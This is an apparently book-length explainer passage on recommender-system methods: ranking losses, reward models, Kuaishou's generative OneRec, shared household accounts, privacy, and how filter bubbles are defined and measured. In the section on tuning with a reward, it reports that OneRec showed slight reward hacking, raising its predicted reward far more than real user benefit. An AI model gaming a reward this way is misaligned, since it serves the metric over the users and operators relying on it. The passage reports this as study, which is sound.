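In the earlier example, the comedy scores 0.74 and the documentary 0.27, a gap of 0.47. This gives a probability of about 0.62 that the user prefers the comedy. If the user watched the comedy and not the documentary, the loss is about 0.49. The software then changes the vectors slightly to reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.1 and no penalty on large numbers, the user's vector moves from (0.90, 0.20) to about (0.93, 0.17), the comedy's vector moves towards the user's, and the documentary's moves away, to about (0.07, 0.89). The probability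 rises to 0.64. The software repeats this with random pairs until the predictions stop improving.

One small step has therefore changed both the user's vector and the documentary's. All users share the same item vectors, so the documentary's predicted scores also change for other people, including some who might have loved it.

### The same loss in chatbot training

Developers of chatbots use this loss as well. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired contests in which each contestant has a strength *s*, and

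$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score *r*, by minimising

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(q, a_{\text{preferred}}) - r(q, a_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

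where *q* is the question and *a* an answer. This is the loss from Bayesian personalised ranking with a question in place of a user and answers in place of films. Two answers with scores of 0.74 and 0.27 would again give a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.49.

A recommender has one set of item vectors but learns a separate vector for each user, so it can rank the same items in opposite orders for two people. A standard reward model, by contrast, scores answers on one scale for everyone. If 60 per cent of judges prefer a short answer and 40 per cent a long one, the best-fitting model scores the short answer about 0.41 higher. A chatbot trained to maximise that score will lean towards short answers for everyone, and users who want longer ones will have to ask for them.

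Chatbot developers have relied heavily on paid judges, who read two answers and compare them using written guidelines. A recommender learns from what people choose to watch in their own time, which is cheaper to collect and arguably more sincere. But a person recorded as choosing a comedy over a documentary may not have known the documentary existed, and so may never have compared the two. Chatbot companies also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and streaming services also run surveys.

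### Learning to rank search results from clicks

A search engine typically starts with one scoring function for everybody. The function uses features of the query and the page, such as whether the words match the title, how many sites link to the page and how recent it is. Rendle and his co-authors note that earlier work on learning to rank produced a single ranking this way, and they designed their method to produce one for each person.

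Paid raters can provide the training data, but clicks are far more plentiful, though they need careful interpretation because people read from the top. In 2002 the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims proposed that if somebody skips the first two results and clicks the third, the software should treat the third as preferred to both. The rule doesn't rank the third against the fourth, which the person may not have read. Each inferred preference serves as a training pair, much like a watched and an unwatched film.

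This rule can only provide evidence for moving a lower result up, so engineers also correct for position directly, with the inverse propensity weights described earlier. Suppose that in 100 searches everybody looks at the top result and 30 people click it, while only 20 people look as far as the fifth result and 10 of them click it. The top result has three times as many clicks, but 50 per cent of the people who saw the fifth result clicked it, compared with 30 per cent for the top result. Weighting each click on the fifth result by 100/20 gives it 50 adjusted clicks, compared with 30 for the top result. Engineers have to estimate how often people look at each position, for instance by swapping results at random in a small share of searches.

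A search engine can also use location and history as features in its scoring function. A search for "plumber" is almost useless without a location, which the engine can estimate from the device or the network connection. Location can also settle what a word means, since "football" usually means a different sport in Chicago than in Manchester. Recent searches can do the same. Somebody who has just searched for big cats and now types "jaguar" probably wants the animal. An engine that keeps a longer record may also give a small boost to sites the person often opens. These personal features should make little difference to a query such as "height of Everest", because they can only reorder pages about the mountain.

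### Histories as sequences

Plain matrix factorisation gives a person one vector and ignores the order of events. It treats someone who watched two comedies last month and a documentary last night the same as someone who watched the documentary last month and the comedies last night. Sequence models recompute the person's vector from their ordered history at each visit.

The model of Netflix viewing that Zielnicki and colleagues built computes the user vector with a simple form of attention, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the context. If a user watches two comedies, each at (0.8, 0.1), and then a documentary at (0.1, 0.9), equal weights give a user vector of about (0.57, 0.37). This scores another comedy like those at 0.49 and another documentary at 0.39. If the model has learned to give more weight to last night's viewing, and assigns 0.6 to the documentary and 0.2 to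 each comedy, the vector becomes (0.38, 0.58). The documentary then scores 0.56 and the comedy 0.36.

This design also saves memory. The software stores vectors for the titles and a set of shared rules for combining them, so its size does not grow with the number of users. The same rules apply to a new member after only a few plays. To train a sequence model, engineers typically hide the next item in a real history, have the model predict it, and adjust the model's numbers whenever it is wrong.

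### Generating the codes of the next item

A conventional sequence model compares its prediction with a separate identifier for every item. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* that generative recommenders break each item into a short series of codes and produce those codes one after another, as a chatbot produces words. Netflix's GenPage can give each title its own symbol because there are only a few thousand titles. This is harder for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with about 400 million daily users, because it has billions of videos and constantly adds new ones.

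The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) explains how Kuaishou makes its codes, which engineers call semantic IDs. Software turns a video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames into a list of numbers, adjusted so that videos that appeal to the same people get similar numbers. It groups all the videos into clusters, and the number of the nearest cluster becomes a video's first code. It then subtracts the centre of that cluster from the video's numbers, groups the remainders into new clusters to get the second code, and repeats this for the third. The first code might correspond to cookery and the later ones to finer distinctions, although the clusters have no labels. With 8,192 clusters at each stage, there are about 550 billion possible combinations of three codes.

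The probability of recommending a video is the product of three predictions:

$$P(c_1,c_2,c_3 \mid h) = P(c_1 \mid h)\; P(c_2 \mid h, c_1)\; P(c_3 \mid h, c_1, c_2)$$

Here *h* is the user's history. If the model gives the correct codes probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the video's probability is their product, 0.006. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 5.1. Training reduces the loss by making the codes of videos from real histories more likely.

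Codes help with new items because a video uploaded a minute ago shares codes with older ones. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), also from Kuaishou, describes a test in which 34 per cent of the items to predict had identifiers that never appeared in training, but only 12 per cent had unfamiliar code patterns. Conventional ranking models can also use the codes, and *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) lists Google, Kuaishou and Meta among the companies that have used them this way. Converting items to codes loses some detail. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) cites evidence that the conversion substantially changes which items count as each other's close neighbours.

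Some of these systems start from a language model trained on a great deal of text. *PLUM* (2025) describes one that YouTube has launched to find candidate videos. General knowledge doesn't replace behavioural data, however. OneReason's developers gave several general-purpose models descriptions of what people had watched and bought, and asked what those people would choose next. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a correct product among its 64 best guesses for 1.4 per cent of users, compared with 5.5 per cent for OneReason, a much smaller model trained on Kuaishou's logs. For live streams the figures were 7.2 and 21.1 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the general models, which had to describe an item in words for a separate search to find. But they also had no record of which items appeal to the same people, which collaborative filtering has depended on since the 1990s.

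### Tuning with a reward

A model that only predicts the next item learns to imitate a log shaped by an earlier system. Kuaishou's engineers thought this limited how good OneRec could become, so they added reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes items, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to propose items that score highly.

The scores come from a reward model. Kuaishou trains it on clicks, likes, comments, viewing time and other responses, and it combines them into one number for a given user and video. Like the reward model behind a chatbot, it learns from feedback and then judges items on which no feedback exists. For a random 1 per cent of the users in the training data, OneRec generates 512 candidates, and the software converts each candidate's reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

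$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose four candidates have rewards of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Their advantages would be 1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1. Training makes the first more likely, leaves the second about as likely as before and makes the others less likely, even if the user would have enjoyed all four.

The technique had side effects at first. After this training, more than half of the codes the model generated matched no real video, until the engineers added a reward for valid codes. OneRec also showed more clips from viral content farms, accounts that repackage other people's videos. Cutting the reward for such clips reduced their exposure by almost 10 per cent without affecting viewing time. In another trial, a change in the training raised the predicted reward by 5.6 per cent but time in the app by only 0.04 per cent. The engineers attributed this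 to slight reward hacking, in which the model scored well in ways that did little for users.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor that takes its rewards directly from users' behaviour. Long videos get longer plays, so the software compares each play with the same user's plays of videos of similar length. Plays in the top quarter by this measure get an advantage of 1, videos the user marked as disliked get −1, and training ignores the rest. In a comparison on the main app, the behavioural reward raised time in the app by 0.30 per cent and comments by 1 per cent, while the reward model raised time by 0.27 per cent and comments by 15 per cent.

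Kuaishou tested both generations for a week on its main app and on a lighter version, Kuaishou Lite. The figures are changes in the time people spent in the app.

| Comparison | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec's own choices, against the older multi-stage system | +0.01% | +0.06% |
| OneRec with the reward model picking from its candidates, against the older system | +0.54% | +1.24% |
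| OneRec-V2, against OneRec | +0.47% | +0.74% |

The company treats a change of 0.1 per cent as statistically significant. On its own, then, OneRec only matched the system it was meant to replace, and its advantage came from letting the reward model choose among its candidates. However, its running costs were about a tenth of the older system's.

OneRec-V2 handled only part of the traffic in its main test. In a smaller group where it handled every request, likes, comments and other interactions rose by 10 to 31 per cent, but views of new videos with little history fell by 45 per cent on Kuaishou and 37 per cent on Kuaishou Lite. The engineers called this a critical challenge. The system's codes should make new videos easier to place, but the result suggests that this is of little use if the reward favours proven ones.

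Reinforcement learning may also worsen the recommendations further down the list. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, trained a generative recommender on five sets of Amazon reviews and then tuned it with a standard reinforcement learning method. On office products, the share of people whose next purchase was among the model's top ten rose by 0.4 percentage points, but the share whose purchase was among the top 500 fell from 52.8 to 47.7 per cent. The other four datasets all showed smaller losses. This matters because companies such as Taobao and Pinterest use generative recommenders to select candidates, passing a hundred or more items to a later ranking stage.

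The cause is similar to what happened to the documentary in Bayesian personalised ranking. The log records only one next item per person, so when the model proposes 16 candidates, at least 15 count as wrong. Many of these are sensible suggestions that similar people went on to buy. Training lowers their scores for everyone with a similar history, and items the model rarely proposes move above them. When the researchers removed the penalties, both the loss and the gain at the top disappeared. Adding a term that preserves the original order of the items the model did not propose recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost on office products and kept the gain.

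### Familiar items and rare interests

For all their differences, these methods give the highest scores to items that resemble a person's past successes. In a neighbourhood method the formula states this openly. Hu and his co-authors showed that their version of matrix factorisation amounts to the same thing, because they could rewrite its prediction as a sum over everything the user has watched:

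$$\hat{p}_{ui} = \sum_{j\ \text{watched}} s^{u}_{ij}\, c_{uj}$$

Each programme a user has watched adds to a candidate programme's score. The amount it adds is its similarity to the candidate, as calculated for that user, multiplied by the system's confidence, based on the viewing log, that the user liked it. When the system recommended *Spider-Man* to one household, five programmes the household had watched accounted for 40 per cent of the score, including cartoon series about Batman and Superman. Sequence models change how much each past item counts, and reinforcement learning favours items that have led to a reward, but both still start from the user's history.

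Collaborative filtering treats items as similar when they appeal to the same people, so its recommendations can cross genres. If fans of courtroom dramas also tend to watch baking contests, it will recommend baking contests to a courtroom drama fan who has never shown any interest in them, whereas a system based on genre labels would not. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, generative recommenders generally kept each user's recommendations more varied than older sequence models did, so the newest methods do not necessarily narrow recommendations more than older ones.

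The methods are weakest on interests that few people share or that the system has rarely served. For example, 1,000 people might have identical vectors and all be people who would enjoy a certain film. If 100 of them have watched it once, they count as ones with a confidence weight of 41, and the other 900 count as zeros with a weight of 1. The best prediction for the group is the weighted average, 0.82. If only one of them has come across the film, the average is 0.04. The film then looks like a poor recommendation, even though the group's taste is the same.

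The vectors' limited size adds to the problem. When the system has only 100 numbers to describe each person, training uses them for the distinctions that explain the most viewing. A taste for steam railways may be represented as a slight variation on a taste for documentaries in general, in which case the system will recommend documentaries on unrelated subjects, such as sharks.

In the set-top box data, accuracy was far higher for popular programmes than for unpopular ones. Once a household had some viewing history, adding more did not help much, perhaps because several people were using the same television. Zielnicki and his co-authors found something similar on Netflix with much newer methods. Titles of middling popularity, with a sizeable but specific audience, gained most from careful targeting, and very niche titles gained less.

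## Shared accounts and household preferences

The methods described so far treat a viewing history as the record of one person's taste, which is often wrong for a family television. Parents, children and guests may all watch through one login, and the log does not show who pressed play.

Suppose two people share an account. One likes only comedy and has the vector (1, 0), and the other likes only factual programmes and has the vector (0, 1). The service has a comedy at (0.9, 0.1), a documentary at (0.1, 0.9) and a comic travel series at (0.6, 0.6). If the system gives the account an average of the two vectors, weighted by how much each person watches, the scores are:

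| Who uses the account | Comedy | Documentary | Comic travel series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy fan alone | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Documentary fan alone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Both, equally | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Both, with the comedy fan doing 80% of the viewing | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

If both people watch equally, the system ranks the travel series first, although it is neither person's first choice. If one watches more, the ranking mainly reflects that person's preferences, and the documentary comes last. A sequence model that gives extra weight to recent plays can also favour the preferences of whoever watched last, so after an afternoon of cartoons, the parents' page may be filled with cartoons that evening.

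Shared accounts can also make recommendations worse for people who live alone. If many fathers who like science fiction share accounts with sons who like cartoons, collaborative filtering may link the two genres and start offering cartoons to a man who lives alone and watches science fiction. Jing, Lian and Wang (2025), in *Revealing, Analyzing, and Mitigating the Adverse Impact of Shared Accounts*, simulated this with data on clothing, beauty products and short videos. They left one group of single-user accounts unchanged and swapped items between the other accounts to create shared ones. Accuracy for the unchanged accounts fell by 11 to 40 per cent, depending on the dataset and the measure. The simulation deliberately mixed dissimilar items, so the loss on a real service might be smaller. The researchers recovered the lost accuracy by also giving the system the items' pictures and descriptions,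 which link items that are actually alike.

### Separate profiles

The simplest remedy is to ask who is watching. Most streaming services let each member of a household create a profile with its own history, and a viewer picks one before watching. This works well when people do it, but choosing a profile takes effort, especially with a remote control. Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2012) note in *Guess Who Rated This Movie* that services regard login screens as a nuisance that puts people off, and that people keep sharing accounts even when they could have their own.

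A single profile can also have more than one user. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026) documents shared accounts on Netflix and two South Korean services, Wavve and Watcha. One Watcha account had at least 16 users: the owner, four other people with profiles, and 11 more who had borrowed access from one of those five. Profile holders also changed over time, so a newcomer could take over a profile trained on somebody else.

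Many household devices have no equivalent of a profile. O'Reilly's *Recommendations for all of us* describes devices that a whole home uses but the maker ties to one person's identity. What the family plays together then affects that person's own music recommendations.

### Working out who is watching

If nobody picks a profile, the time of day may help identify the viewer. In 2011 a research competition called CAMRa tested how well software could tell household members apart, using data from an online film community. According to *Group Recommendation in Context* (2011), more than 45 teams from 23 countries took part. In one task, teams received 5,450 ratings labelled only by household and had to identify which member had given each one. The task covered 290 households, 272 of them with two members, and the teams had earlier ratings from every member to learn from.

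Bento, Fawaz and colleagues (2011), in *Identifying Users From Their Rating Patterns*, tried several kinds of information:

| Information used | Ratings credited to the wrong member |
|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 51% |
| Which member rates most often | 39% |
| The film and its rating, compared with each member's taste | 37% |
| Day of the week | 11% |
| Day of the week and hour | 5% |
| Day, hour, month and film | 4% |

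Nearly all the useful information for telling household members apart came from the dates of their ratings rather than their tastes. In most of these households, the two members rated films on almost entirely different days. In one, the first person rated films mainly at weekends and the second in the middle of the week.

But those times show when somebody entered a rating, which may not be when they watched the film. Two people who saw it together on Saturday could rate it on different days, and those rating times wouldn't help a system identify them on Saturday night. The method also needs labelled examples from each member, which a service with one shared history doesn't have.

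Television companies have tried to identify viewers without the labels. *User identification within a shared account* describes a method for internet television that looks for periods with distinct tastes, such as after dinner or at weekends, and treats them as different users. Recommendations based on these inferred users were three to eight times as good as those from a basic method that compared whole accounts. Clark, Paiement and Provost (2016), in *Who's Watching TV?*, instead estimated the probability that each member of a household was watching. According to the journal version, the software first learns what people watch when they live alone, then adapts those patterns to each household's history.

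The device is another clue to who is watching. A phone usually has one user, so it identifies the viewer fairly reliably. Knowing the device helps much less with the living-room television, where the problem of shared use is worst.

### Splitting one history into several

Zhang and colleagues asked whether the ratings alone, without times or labels, would be enough to separate the people behind an account. They assumed that each person's ratings follow the matrix factorisation model, and looked for the division of the films that fits best:

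$$\min_{u,\,z,\,I}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\left(r_j - z_{I(j)} - u_{I(j)}\cdot v_j\right)^2$$

Here $r_j$ is the account's rating of film *j*, $v_j$ is the film's vector, and *m* is the number of films. $I(j)$ is the software's estimate of which member rated the film, $u$ is that member's taste vector, and $z$ is their tendency to give high ratings. The software starts by randomly dividing the films between two hypothetical members. It fits a taste vector to each member's films, assigns each film to the member whose vector better predicts its rating, and repeats these two steps.

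To test this, the researchers merged the ratings of each two-person household in the CAMRa data and tried to separate them again. They did clearly better than chance for 41 per cent of households, compared with 88 per cent of random pairs of Netflix customers. Couples presumably have more in common than strangers do, which makes them harder to tell apart. The method failed mainly where the two people had similar tastes, and in those households a single profile serves both reasonably well anyway.

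The researchers compared a six-film list from a single merged profile with a list that used split profiles to pick three films for each inferred person. The second list included 14 per cent more of the films that the members rated highest. But the split profiles were about 14 per cent worse at predicting ratings in general, because the two members rated most films similarly and a single profile predicted those ratings well. A blend of the merged and split profiles improved on both.

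Estimating how many people use an account is much harder. Two taste vectors always fit a set of ratings at least as well as one, so the software needs a rule for how much the fit must improve before it counts a second person. Zhang and colleagues applied two rules to about 54,000 Netflix customers who had each rated at least 500 films. A standard statistical criterion classed 32 per cent of the accounts as shared and a stricter rule classed 7 per cent, but there was no known true figure to compare them with.

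More recent work on televisions has the same difficulty. Palma, McClean and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the number of household TV profiles based in customer behaviour*, analysed about half a million viewing records from 228 customers of the British company BT. They estimated an average of 4.9 profiles per household from 17 measures of viewing behaviour. When they condensed the same measures into four, the estimate rose to 9.2. They had no record of who lived in the homes, and nine viewers per household seems implausible. The software was probably detecting different habits, and one person can have several.

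Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *DisenReason*, let the number of inferred users vary from one account to the next. Their software condenses an account's history into one vector, infers a user from it, subtracts that user and looks for another in what remains. It stops when a new user closely resembles the previous one. On logs of dramas and films from smart televisions, the next title was among its top five suggestions 82 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the best earlier method for shared accounts and 74 per cent for the best ordinary sequence model. Two older methods designed for shared accounts reached only 67 per cent, less than any of the six ordinary models in the comparison, so splitting an account badly can give worse predictions than not splitting it. A good score shows only that the split helps to predict what the account plays next, and the inferred users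 may not correspond to real people.

*MODEM* (2024) describes a model for shared televisions and tablets that Kuaishou has tested on its live service. The model divides the account's viewing history into sessions and works out which ones matter for the current viewer. In an A/B test it raised watch time by 0.55 per cent, about the same gain as OneRec brought on the company's main app. However, total watch time can rise even if only the heaviest viewer in each home benefits.

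### Recommending without knowing who is there

A service may not need to identify the viewer if its page includes titles for everyone who shares the account. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing the space equally among the inferred users, so if there are 20 places and two users, each gets their ten best titles.

*Top-N Recommendation for Shared Accounts* (Verstrepen and Goethals, 2015) adapts the neighbourhood method so that a title can score highly based on only part of the account's history, without inferring individual users. Suppose an account has played ten titles, two of them about steam railways. A new railway documentary has a similarity of 0.8 to those two and zero to the rest, while a popular drama has a similarity of 0.3 to all ten. Averaged over the whole history, the documentary scores 0.16 and the drama 0.3. If the system averages over only the two titles most similar to each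 candidate, the documentary scores 0.8 and the drama still scores 0.3.

This protects a minority taste, whether it belongs to a second person or is the only viewer's occasional interest. But two accidental plays can also look like a taste. Jing and colleagues point out that the 2015 experiments created shared accounts by merging randomly chosen users, which probably makes the tastes easier to separate than in a real family.

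### Choosing one film for three people

When people watch together, a page with something for each of them doesn't settle which film to put on. The system needs a rule for combining their preferences, and different rules can give different answers. Suppose three members of a household would rate three films as follows:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 5 | 3 | 4 |
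| Second member | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Third member | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | **4.0** | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Lowest score | 2 | **3** | 2 |
| Average weighted by viewing time | 2.9 | 3.7 | **4.4** |

The plain average picks film A, which two people love and the third dislikes. A rule called least misery picks the film whose lowest score is highest, here film B. Nobody dislikes film B, but it is nobody's favourite, and the first member likes it least of the three. The last row assumes that the third member does 70 per cent of the viewing and the others 15 per cent each, which makes film C the choice, although the second member dislikes it. Film C scores higher than film A once the third member's share passes 40 per cent.

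A system that learns from one undivided history applies something close to the weighted rule by default. No one would propose that rule for a family film night, since it gives the most say to whoever watches most on other nights. If the same people choose together every week, the plain average can go against the same person each time. Taking turns would be fairer, but the system would have to keep track of whose turn it is.

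Apple's For All of You feature uses the taste and viewing history of each profile on an Apple TV to find something that works for everyone. This is close to the aim of least misery, and it depends on people having kept their profiles separate.

### Variety within a household

When a household shares an account, the interests of a member who watches less can disappear from the recommendations even if that person's taste has not changed. A documentary fan who accounts for a fifth of the viewing sees mostly comedies, so they have fewer chances to play a documentary, and their share of the viewing history may shrink further.

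A mixed history can also widen what each person sees. A parent may discover a Korean series because a teenager watched the first episode on the same account, and separate profiles would remove that suggestion. The studies above mainly measure accuracy or watch time, neither of which shows how often such discoveries happen.

Sharing also makes variety hard to measure. If one person watches only cartoons and another only thrillers, their joint account looks varied although neither watches widely. When they set up separate profiles, the measured variety drops sharply, even if both keep watching the same things. Researchers who treat each account as one person can therefore mistake a change in how a household logs in for a change in what its members watch.

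### The privacy cost

Zhang and colleagues suggest that sharing an account gives people some privacy, perhaps without their realising it, because it hides who lives in the home. Software that identifies individual viewers removes that protection. From star ratings alone, the software inferred two users of one Netflix account. Among the eight films it assigned most confidently to each, one user had four children's and family films and the other had four dramas, which suggests a child and an adult. A system that recognises people by the day and hour they watch also reveals when each of them tends to be at home.

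The same inference is valuable to advertisers. A major American television provider has used the method from *Who's Watching TV?* to target advertisements. Fox has reportedly agreed to buy Roku, which makes streaming devices and software for televisions, for $22 billion. In *Testing Smart TV Tracking*, Côté (2026) sees access to household viewing data as part of the reason for the deal.

Many smart televisions also identify whatever is on the screen, including programmes from other companies' services. *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (2024) lists six settings that owners have to change to opt out on a Samsung set and 11 on an LG. One of the 11 turns off LG's content recommendations.

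## What a filter bubble is

A filter bubble is a narrowing that people attribute to algorithmic personalisation, but the term has no agreed meaning beyond that. Some researchers use it for a narrow set of recommendations, and others for narrow viewing habits or hardened tastes and opinions. Much of the dispute over whether filter bubbles exist comes from people measuring different things.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

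In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, imagined a newspaper edited for a single reader, which he called the Daily Me. It would mix headline news with stories about people the reader knew and places the reader would soon visit. He didn't expect anyone to want it all the time. On a Sunday afternoon, he thought, people might prefer the Daily Us, with a crossword and stories on subjects they never knew interested them, so he imagined a knob for turning personalisation up or down.

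The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treated the Daily Me as a warning. *Republic.com* (Sunstein, 2001) argues that democracy depends on shared experiences and on people meeting ideas they would not have chosen in advance. In an essay from the same year, *Democracy and the Internet*, Sunstein compared personalised media with newspapers, magazines and broadcasters. Somebody reading a city paper may come across a story about Germany or crime in Los Angeles, and thousands of other people see the same front page. Sunstein also worried about group polarisation, in which like-minded people who talk among themselves tend to end up with a more extreme version of their original view.

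People set most of the filters in Sunstein's examples themselves, such as on a website where users listed the news they wanted. By 2011 software was doing much more of the choosing. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his book *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser described "prediction engines" that use what a person has done, and what similar people like, to estimate what that person wants. Together these engines create "a unique universe of information for each of us". Pariser thought this differed from choosing a partisan television channel in three ways: each person is alone in the bubble, cannot see how it works, and never decided to enter it.

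According to Communications of the ACM, Pariser dates the filter bubble's arrival to when Google extended personalised search to everyone. His best-known example comes from a few months later, in the spring of 2010. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, he asked two friends to search for "BP". One saw news about the spill and the other saw investment information. Both friends were educated, left-leaning women from the same part of the United States, according to the passage that Bruns (2019) quotes in *Filter bubble*. The example therefore shows one of them missing important news, rather than Google tailoring results to each woman's politics.

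Pariser moved freely between several complaints. On The Diane Rehm Show (*Eli Pariser*, 2011), he said that websites win people back by agreeing with them, and that stories about the war in Afghanistan lose out to celebrity gossip because fewer people click on them, so readers miss their "information vegetables". In an interview with The Marginalian (2011), he objected to getting "the same stuff, over and over again", which is a complaint about lost discovery. His book adds the loss of a common frame of reference. Looking back in 2015, in an article republished by Gizmodo, he said the book had really been about self-confirming media and the neglect of important news.

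Addressing one of these complaints may not address another. If everyone saw the same front page, they would have shared experiences again, but the page could still consist of celebrity gossip. If a service explained why it had chosen each item, its filtering would no longer be hidden, although the items would be the same.

### Exposure, behaviour and preferences

Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, sorted studies by where they looked for the bubble. They identified 116 relevant papers and analysed 40 of them in batches of ten, stopping when further papers added no new ideas. They chose some batches deliberately, for example to include more work from outside computer science, so their results show the range of meanings but not how common each one is.

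Some studies treat a filter bubble as a narrowing of exposure, meaning what the system shows. One compared the range of topics and political positions in the recommendations on two news websites. Other studies measure behaviour, specifically whether people click on, watch or read a narrower range of things. These studies often simulate users over many rounds of recommendations. A third group measures changes in preferences, such as whether opinions grow firmer under one ranking algorithm than under another. Some studies measure more than one of these.

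Suppose a viewer likes comedies and documentaries equally, and her streaming service cuts documentaries from half of her homepage to a tenth. This narrows her exposure. Her behaviour stays the same if she searches for documentaries and watches as many as before, but it narrows too if searching is too much trouble and she mostly watches comedies. Even then, her preferences may not have changed. If she were choosing from a friend's DVDs on holiday, she might still pick a documentary half the time. The service's log can't show whether her preferences have changed, because it would contain the same comedies either way.

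Definitions also differ on whether a filter bubble has to develop over time. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) collects several definitions. One describes an information network that leaves out relevant voices, while another requires the variety of a person's recommendations to fall over time. A feed that has always left out one of the main political parties is a filter bubble by the first definition, but not necessarily by the second.

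### Echo chambers, selective exposure and rabbit holes

An echo chamber is a group of people who mostly hear from others who agree with them. In an interview with Harvard Law School, Sunstein traced echo chambers to free choice, since many people enjoy reading things that confirm their opinions. In an individual, this preference is called selective exposure. It doesn't depend on software, since a person can practise it by buying the same party's newspaper for forty years.

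Albert and colleagues use "filter bubble" only for cases where the recommender is the main cause, and treat the other two as driven mainly by the user. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because the recommender learns from the user's choices, so a one-sided feed usually has both causes.

A rabbit hole leads towards more extreme or more specialised material, though the diversity of the material may not change. For example, a person might watch equal numbers of cookery and dieting videos every month while the dieting videos progress from salads to prolonged fasting. A measure of diversity would not detect this, so Stray and colleagues want researchers to measure the slant of content separately.

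### Measuring variety

The most common measure of variety is Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory. If $p_g$ is the share of a person's viewing that belongs to genre *g*, then

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g$$

Entropy is zero for somebody who watches a single genre, and it rises as viewing spreads more evenly over more genres. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, runs the other way:

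$$HHI = \sum_g p_g^2$$

It is the probability that two plays drawn at random from a person's history, with the first put back before the second is drawn, belong to the same genre.

| Viewing | Entropy | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| One genre only | 0 bits | 1 |
| Two genres, 90/10 | 0.47 bits | 0.82 |
| Two genres, 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| Four genres, equal shares | 2 bits | 0.25 |

Both measures depend on how the service defines its categories. A person who divides their time equally between Danish and Swedish crime dramas has an entropy of 1 bit if the service counts those as two genres, and zero if it counts them as one. Short histories also distort the results, since anyone who has played only one title has an entropy of zero.

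The same formula can measure diversity for one person or a whole population. If one person watches only comedies and another only documentaries, each has an individual diversity of zero. But their combined viewing is half comedy and half documentary, so their aggregate diversity is 1 bit.

Individual and aggregate diversity can move in opposite directions. If four people each watch a different genre, individual diversity is zero and aggregate diversity is 2 bits. If a recommender then leads all four to split their time equally between the same two genres, their viewing becomes alike. Each person's individual diversity rises to 1 bit, but aggregate diversity falls to 1 bit.

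This convergence is nearly the opposite of Pariser's picture of a person alone in a bubble. Popularity bias, the tendency to over-recommend popular items because they generate more data, encourages it. Even an unpersonalised list of the week's ten biggest hits steers everyone to the same titles.

To see how unequally a catalogue's titles share the audience, researchers often use the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. With *n* titles in order from least to most played, and $x_i$ plays for the title in position *i*,

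$$G = \frac{2\sum_i i\,x_i}{n\sum_i x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

The Gini coefficient is zero if every title gets the same number of plays and close to 1 if a single title in a large catalogue gets them all. Four films with 10, 10, 10 and 70 plays have a coefficient of 0.45. If the service adds 96 films that nobody plays, the coefficient rises to 0.98, although nobody has changed what they watch. The entropy and the Herfindahl index of the plays stay the same. A rising Gini coefficient may therefore reflect a growing catalogue rather than a shift in viewing towards fewer titles.

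### Narrower than what?

A low score on any of these measures isn't enough to show a filter bubble, because the page has to be narrower than something else. Take a comedy fan on a service that holds equal numbers of comedies and documentaries:

| | Comedies | Documentaries | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles drawn at random from the catalogue | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| The fan's personalised page | 80% | 20% | 0.72 |
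| The most popular titles | 90% | 10% | 0.47 |
| What the fan watched before joining | 95% | 5% | 0.29 |

The personalised page is less varied than a random selection, but more varied than the fan's old habits or the popular titles that might replace it if the service stopped personalising. To find out what the recommender causes, researchers need to compare the page with what the same person would have come across without the recommender. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers estimate it, preferably with an A/B test.

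A woman who listens only to jazz and has set her music service to play nothing else has a genre entropy of zero. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues (2016), in *Should we worry about filter bubbles?*, would call this self-selected personalisation, as opposed to pre-selected personalisation, which algorithms carry out without the user deliberately choosing it. If she would otherwise have bought only jazz records, the service has not narrowed her listening, and it may have introduced her to many more kinds of jazz. The case is less clear if she also used to play some blues and the service stopped offering it after her first month. Her listening is then narrower than before, but she might have lost interest in the blues anyway.

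A feed can also be varied in one respect and uniform in another. A feed split equally among sport, cookery, science and politics scores 2 bits by subject, but zero by viewpoint if all its political posts support the same party. Such a feed fits Pariser's complaint about self-confirming media but not his complaint about lost discovery.

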